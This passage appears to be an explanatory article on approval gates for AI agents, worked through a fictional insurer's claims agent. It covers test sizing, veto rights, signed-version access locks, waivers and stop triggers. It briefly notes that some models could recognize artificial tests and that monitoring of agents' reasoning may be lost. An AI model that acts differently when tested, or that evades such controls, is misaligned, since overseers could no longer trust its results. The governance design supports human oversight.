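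SB 53 would probably not protect such conversations, because it covers reports to the authorities and to responsible people inside the company, but not to outside evaluators. Korbak also wrote that he had warned colleagues for months about losing the ability to monitor AI agents' reasoning. Those warnings might be protected if he had reasonable cause to believe that they revealed a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe.

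OpenAI announced on October 9 that it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors. Those contracts could specify which records assessors may see, what employees may tell them, and who settles disputes over confidentiality. Under the accord, OpenAI has until December 31 to hire at least one auditor.

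## How to build a gate: a worked design

A fictional health insurer wants an AI agent to decide requests for urgent treatment. Hospitals send the insurer about 200 requests a day, for treatment such as emergency surgery and transfers. The agent would read the patient's records and policy, then approve or deny payment. All figures about the insurer and its agent are invented, but the calculations would work the same way for a real insurer.

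The worst common failure would be a wrongful denial, in which the agent refuses treatment that the patient needs and the policy covers. The board tolerates at most 1 wrongful denial per 1,000 requests. That could mean 73 patients a year, and directors should see this number before they agree to the limit. They accept the limit because independent doctors rechecked a sample of past decisions and found that the insurer's staff wrongly deny about 4 in 1,000 requests, or 292 a year.

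### The burden of proof

The team that wants to launch has to show the agent is ready, and nobody has to show that it isn't. An organization can reverse this rule without noticing, as NASA and one of its contractors did the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch in January 1986.

Morton Thiokol made the space shuttle's booster rockets, whose joints were sealed with rubber O-rings. Its engineers advised against launching with the seals colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. Witnesses told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that a NASA manager said he was appalled by this advice but would not launch against it. Thiokol's managers asked for a five-minute break, which lasted about half an hour. During it, one of them told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take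 off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then reversed its advice. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that his side had been expected to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe" to launch. Lund agreed: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Another Thiokol manager said NASA's remarks made little difference to him, but Lund's account is persuasive because it reflects badly on Lund.

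Normally, the lack of data on very cold seals would have been a reason to wait. With the burden of proof reversed, it helped the case for launching, because Boisjoly could not quantify the danger. He also could not have proved that the seals would fail. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that five of them held, so a prediction that all would fail would have been wrong. Wrongful denials by an AI agent would also be rare, and a critic could seldom prove in advance that one would occur.

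Under the insurer's gate, an unanswered question therefore counts as an unmet condition. If the approvers cannot agree, the agent stays out of use. If one of them refuses to sign, nobody else may sign in their place. Allan McDonald, who ran Thiokol's booster rocket project, refused to sign off on the Challenger launch, and his boss signed instead.

### What the agent must show

The board approves these conditions before anyone runs the tests:

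| Condition | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Wrongful denials | At most 1 in 1,000 requests, at 95% confidence |
| Groups of patients | The same limit for each group the board names; until the agent meets it, a doctor decides that group's denials |
| Wrong approvals | At most 5% of a random sample |
| Speed | An answer or a handover to staff within 30 minutes for 99% of requests |
| Appeals | A doctor calls back within an hour in 95% of cases, day and night |
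| Fallback | Staff take over all requests within an hour in an unannounced drill |
| Access | Every attempt to run an unapproved version fails |
| Objections | The head of validation has resolved each one in writing |
| Law | Lawyers confirm in writing that automated denials are legal wherever the agent will work |

A team can game almost any single measure. An agent that approved everything would have no wrongful denials, so the gate also limits wrong approvals. The agent could avoid denials by repeatedly asking hospitals for more documents, so a request still undecided after four hours counts as a denial. To keep the developers from choosing easy test cases, the validation team draws requests at random from the past year and keeps them secret from the developers.

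Doctors judge each request without seeing the insurer's original decision or the agent's answer. Their judgments serve as the answer key, because scoring the agent against the insurer's past decisions would reward it for repeating the staff's mistakes.

### How many requests the test needs

By the rule of three, the team needs about 3,000 representative requests with no wrongful denial to support the board's limit. The team's 300-request pilot had none, but that supports a limit of only 1 in 100. An agent with five times the permitted rate would still have a 22% chance of completing such a pilot without a wrongful denial (0.995^300).

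If the test finds one wrongful denial, it needs more requests. Let λ be the number of wrongful denials to expect in n requests if the agent's rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, so that λ = n/1,000. Setting the chance of finding one or none at 5% gives

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 4.74 and n ≈ 4,740.

The doctors who judge the requests will also miss some errors. If they miss a fifth, the test can detect only 0.8 wrongful denials per 1,000 requests from an agent at the limit, and it needs a quarter more requests:

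| Wrongful denials found | Requests needed if doctors catch every error | Requests needed if they miss a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 3,750 |
| One | 4,740 | 5,930 |

The team must fix the size of the test in advance. Suppose it planned 3,000 requests but would extend the test to 4,740 if it found one wrongful denial. An agent exactly at the limit would then have two chances to pass, and would pass nearly 8% of the time instead of 5%.

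A 4,740-request test that allows one error is also less likely to fail a good agent. An agent that wrongly denies only 1 in 10,000 requests would fail the 3,000-request test about 25% of the time but the larger test only about 8% of the time, so the insurer chooses the larger test.

This is less work than it sounds, because the doctors only need to look for wrongful denials among the requests the agent denied. If the agent denies a tenth of requests, they have 474 denials to judge. The validation team mixes these with 426 approvals, to check for wrong approvals, and 100 requests that specialists have already agreed the insurer should pay for. The share of these 100 that the doctors reject estimates the share of wrongful denials they would miss. Two doctors spend 20 minutes each on every one of the 1,000 files, which takes about 670 hours in total, or less than two weeks' work for ten doctors.

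Several requests for the same patient count as one, because they are not independent. Each patient group also needs separate figures. About a tenth of patients have translated medical records, so that group accounts for only about 474 of the 4,740 requests, which is too few to support the same limit.

### Independent challenge

Banks have used statistical models to make loan decisions for decades. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 11-7. The guidance asked for "effective challenge" of these models, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. It said this depended on incentives, competence and influence.

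The insurer applies all three to its head of validation, who reports to the board's risk committee. The committee sets the pay for this post, with no bonus for launches or savings on claims. The validation team includes an emergency doctor and a statistician. Influence is harder to arrange, but the 2011 guidance suggests checking for it by looking for cases in which validation changed a model or its use, and directors can ask for a list of them.

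The guidance also warned that a model's users are less likely to question errors that benefit them. A wrongful denial saves the claims department money, so the validation team does not rely on the department's managers alone to find such errors. It also asks hospitals and patients for cases, because they have the opposite incentive.

Regulators withdrew SR 11-7 in April 2026. Under its replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), effective challenge remains, and challengers should still have the standing to bring about changes. But banks may use a model before validation is complete in some circumstances, such as "an urgent business need", if they add controls. An insurer should copy that exception only with a strict limit, because people who have promised a launch will almost always consider it urgent.

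The new guidance is also unenforceable and does not cover generative AI or AI agents. The OCC's bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), calls these technologies "novel and rapidly evolving" and says a request for information about how banks use them will follow.

In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) published a framework to help its examiners assess banks' AI systems and autonomous agents. OCC (2026) suggests that controls should depend on the consequences of failure rather than on how sophisticated the system is. A simple agent that can start transactions may be more dangerous than an advanced model that only drafts documents. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the framework imposes no new requirements on banks.

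Regulators are asking how banks limit AI agents, approve and audit the agents' actions, and shut them down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). None of this guidance binds a health insurer, but its board could put the same questions to its managers.

### Who decides

AI developers' published policies often leave unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found this problem when it scored 12 developers on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most developers also used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development. The median score for risk governance, the category that includes decision-making, was 20%. Seven of the 12 scored zero for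 involving internal audit.

A developer that combined the best governance practices of all 12 developers would have scored 75%, so most of the needed practices already exist somewhere in the industry. The scores measure what companies wrote down, not what they do. Some companies have since changed their policies, including Anthropic, which had the highest overall score at 34%.

The insurer puts its decision rights in one table:

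| Decision | Who asks | Who must approve | Who can block it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First live use, or permission to deny without a doctor | Head of claims | Chief medical officer, head of validation and the board | Any of the three |
| An update | Product team | Head of validation | Chief medical officer |
| A waiver | Head of claims | Board's risk committee | Head of validation |
| An emergency stop | Any duty doctor, validator or security engineer | Nobody | Nobody |
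| A restart | Head of claims | Chief medical officer and head of validation | Board's risk committee |

Any of these staff can stop the agent immediately, but restarting it takes two senior people, because an unnecessary stop does much less harm than a wrongful denial. The board makes only the few largest decisions, so it does not need to meet for every update.

Directors do not need to understand a language model to see that reviewers missed 20 of 100 known errors, though a common objection is that they know too little about AI to make even those decisions. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a board of technical experts with binding authority, but for a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area. An insurer could probably manage with one technical expert on its board and an adviser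 whom the board pays directly.

They are less able to tell whether the conditions themselves are right. Outside experts should therefore review the conditions before testing starts, when nobody yet has a result to defend.

Hastings-Woodhouse also wants staff objections to go through a process that must resolve them, with a representative to speak for anyone who wishes to stay anonymous. The insurer adopts both ideas. Thiokol's engineers stated their objections, but their managers were free to ignore them.

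### Locking out unapproved versions

The agent cannot reach the claims system without a digital credential. The insurer arranges for only the approved version to get one:

1. The validation team packages everything it tested: the model version, instructions, tools, settings and policy documents. Software calculates a fingerprint of the package, a short code that changes if anyone edits even one character.
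2. Once the approvers agree, two people in the security department sign the fingerprint with a digital key. Nobody in claims or product development can use the key, and one of the two signatories reports to the risk committee.
3. The claims system checks the fingerprint and signature of whatever is running. If they match, it issues a credential that lasts 24 hours. If they don't, requests go to staff.
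4. Approving and denying payment need separate permissions, so the insurer can allow one without the other.

The 2011 bank guidance similarly called for controls so that only approved parties could alter a model's code, and a log of every change. The insurer's log goes to the directors automatically, which makes it harder for a chief executive to pressure the security department into signing.

The fingerprint doesn't cover the underlying model if it runs on a supplier's computers, because the insurer cannot inspect it there. The contract therefore names a fixed version and requires notice of any change. Each morning the insurer sends the agent the same 200 old requests and withdraws the agent's credential if the answers change more than usual. A small change to the model could still go undetected.

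Internal audit tests the lock every quarter by trying to run an altered version.

### Waivers

NASA's process for waiving launch rules hid the O-ring problem from the people who needed to know about it. After a seal failed on a flight in 1985, the manager of the booster project placed a constraint on later launches, then waived it for six flights in a row. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that senior launch officials knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers.

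At the insurer, only the board's risk committee can grant a waiver, and the head of validation can block it. Each waiver lasts at most 60 days. A second waiver of the same condition goes to the full board. When a waiver expires, the claims system stops renewing the agent's credential, so the exception ends by default.

Nobody can waive the limit on wrongful denials, the access lock or the legal confirmation. The board's evidence pack lists every current waiver, and the insurer publishes its waivers each year, as US federal agencies must.

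### When to stop and when to look again

Once the agent can deny requests by itself, doctors will recheck every denial by the end of the next day. The agent loses its permission to deny if:

- the doctors confirm three wrongful denials within a block of 1,000 requests;
- a patient dies or suffers serious injury after a wrongful denial;
- the agent does something outside its permissions;
- the doctors fall more than a day behind with their checks.

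Three is a compromise between catching a bad agent quickly and avoiding false alarms. If the doctors miss a fifth of errors, an agent with exactly the permitted error rate would trigger the first condition in about 5% of blocks. An agent with five times that rate would trigger it in 76% of blocks, so the insurer would probably catch it within a week. False alarms are tolerable because the agent can keep approving requests while doctors take over the denials.

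Hastings-Woodhouse recommends setting the threshold for reporting a danger well below the threshold for stopping. The insurer therefore reports even a single confirmed wrongful denial to the chief medical officer and the chair of the risk committee the same day.

Some events reopen approval even if nothing has gone wrong:

- a new underlying model, or a new tool or permission for the agent;
- new policy terms, treatments, states or groups of patients;
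- a 25% rise in the number of requests;
- doctors overturning more than 5% of the agent's denials;
- a new chief medical officer who has not taken over responsibility for the agent within ten working days.

Steptoe points out that an agent can become riskier when its authority changes, even if the model stays the same. The 2011 guidance treated a high override rate as a sign that a model may need revision. The ten-day rule comes from CDDO. Approval also expires after six months.

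### The first meeting: refusal

The head of claims asks the board to let the agent approve and deny requests by itself, because the 300-request pilot found no wrongful denials. The team chose those requests, all from weekdays, and staff have not practiced taking over from the agent. The head of validation will not sign, and the board refuses.

The head of claims correctly replies that delay also harms patients. If the agent meets the limit, each month of delay means at least 18 wrongful denials by staff that the agent would have avoided (200 × 30 × 3/1,000). But if the agent's rate is 1 in 100, it would make 36 more wrongful denials a month than staff do. The pilot makes a rate that high unlikely but can barely rule it out, and it left out nights and weekends.

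The board reduces the delay by specifying what would change its mind. It asks for the planned 4,740-request test and a fallback drill, and says it would consider a limited release even if the agent were not ready to issue denials by itself. CDDO argues, as a principle rather than a finding, that clear rules let departments move faster. This seems right here, because a team that had known the pass marks would not have spent weeks on a pilot that could not meet them.

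### The second meeting: limited release

Eight weeks later the directors receive a one-page evidence pack, with the test results attached:

| Item | Version 2.4 |
|---|---|
| Decision requested | Let the agent approve requests by itself; a doctor decides every request it would deny |
| Worst known fact | It denied emergency eye surgery because the referral was missing a page; the patient could have lost the sight in one eye |
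| Wrongful denials | One found in 4,740; doctors missed 20 of 100 known cases, so the result supports only 1.25 in 1,000. **Not met** |
| Weakest group | Translated records: none found in 474, which supports only 8 in 1,000. **Not met** |
| Wrong approvals | 13 of 426 (3%). Met |
| Speed and law | Met |
| Fallback | Staff took over in 41 minutes. Met |
| Access | All 12 attempts to run an altered version failed. Met |
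| Appeals | Doctors called back within an hour in 91% of cases. **Not met**; 30-day waiver requested while the insurer hires more night doctors |
| Earlier attempts | Version 2.3: no wrongful denials in a 300-request pilot; board refused release |
| Not tested | A sudden surge in requests, as in an epidemic |
| Dissent | The emergency doctor on the validation team wants staff to handle all incomplete referrals. Accepted for the next version; until then, a doctor decides any the agent would deny |

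The agent does not meet the limit for issuing denials by itself. But in a limited release, a patient is wrongly denied only if the agent makes an error and a doctor fails to catch it. If doctors miss a fifth of the agent's errors, the rate of wrongful denials is at most 1.25 × 0.2 = 0.25 in 1,000. Even if they miss three quarters, it is at most about 0.94 in 1,000, just within the limit. The limited release therefore does not need a waiver for wrongful denials.

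This works only if the doctors judge the requests for themselves. Steptoe's summary stresses that human reviewers need enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. At the insurer, doctors decide before they see the agent's answer, and the validation team keeps mixing in some of the agent's approvals so that the doctors can't guess what it decided. The doctors have about 20 denials a day to judge, which is nearly seven hours' work.

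The risk committee grants the 30-day waiver, and the board approves the limited release. The release follows CDDO's schedule for introducing a new version, so the agent handles 5% of requests in the first week, 25% in the second, and all of them after that. Most patients who are due treatment now get a quick approval, which removes much of the harm from delay.

### The third meeting: full approval

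Version 2.5 passes incomplete referrals to staff. The insurer tests it for 34 days on 6,000 live requests from patients whose records need no translation. The team chose that number in advance because, if the doctors still missed a fifth of errors and found one wrongful denial, it would need 5,930 requests to show a rate below 1 in 1,000. The doctors do still miss a fifth of errors, and they find one wrongful denial, so the result supports an upper limit of just under 1 in 1,000. Using real requests also avoids the problem that some OpenAI models could recognize artificial tests.

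All the conditions are now met except the one for translated records, and doctors will continue to decide denials in those cases. The head of claims asks the board to let the agent deny other requests by itself.

Two directors vote against the request. They argue that a doctor's review is cheap at this volume, and that nobody needs a faster denial. The majority answers that doctors take five hours to decide at night, and that patients cannot appeal or look for another way to pay until they have an answer. The board approves it, and the minutes record both arguments.

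The dissenters have a good case, because the agent only just met the limit and the doctors were catching most of its remaining mistakes before they reached a patient. A real board could reasonably keep the limited release permanently, since it may approve a system that meets the conditions but does not have to.

### Frequent updates

The supplier may release a new model every month, so a gate that needs 34 days of testing each time would always be behind. The insurer therefore lets a new version start with permission only to approve, once the head of validation has checked it. Doctors decide the denials until the new version qualifies for permission to deny. This lets the insurer install an urgent security fix the same day.

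Some updates can get that permission quickly. The validation team runs the old and new versions on the same 6,000 stored requests and compares their decisions. If the versions disagree on 1% of requests, doctors have only 60 files to judge. The 2011 bank guidance recommended a similar comparison, and suggested that if an adjusted model did no better than the original, it probably needed more work. A new underlying model still needs a full test and the board's approval, because it may fail in ways that the stored requests do not cover.

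Developers will gradually learn what the stored requests contain, so the validation team replaces a quarter of the requests each month. Even with fresh requests, if the insurer tested 12 versions a year and each was exactly at the limit, each would have a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passed would be 46% (1 − 0.95^12). The doctors' daily checks of live denials are the main protection against a version that passes by luck.
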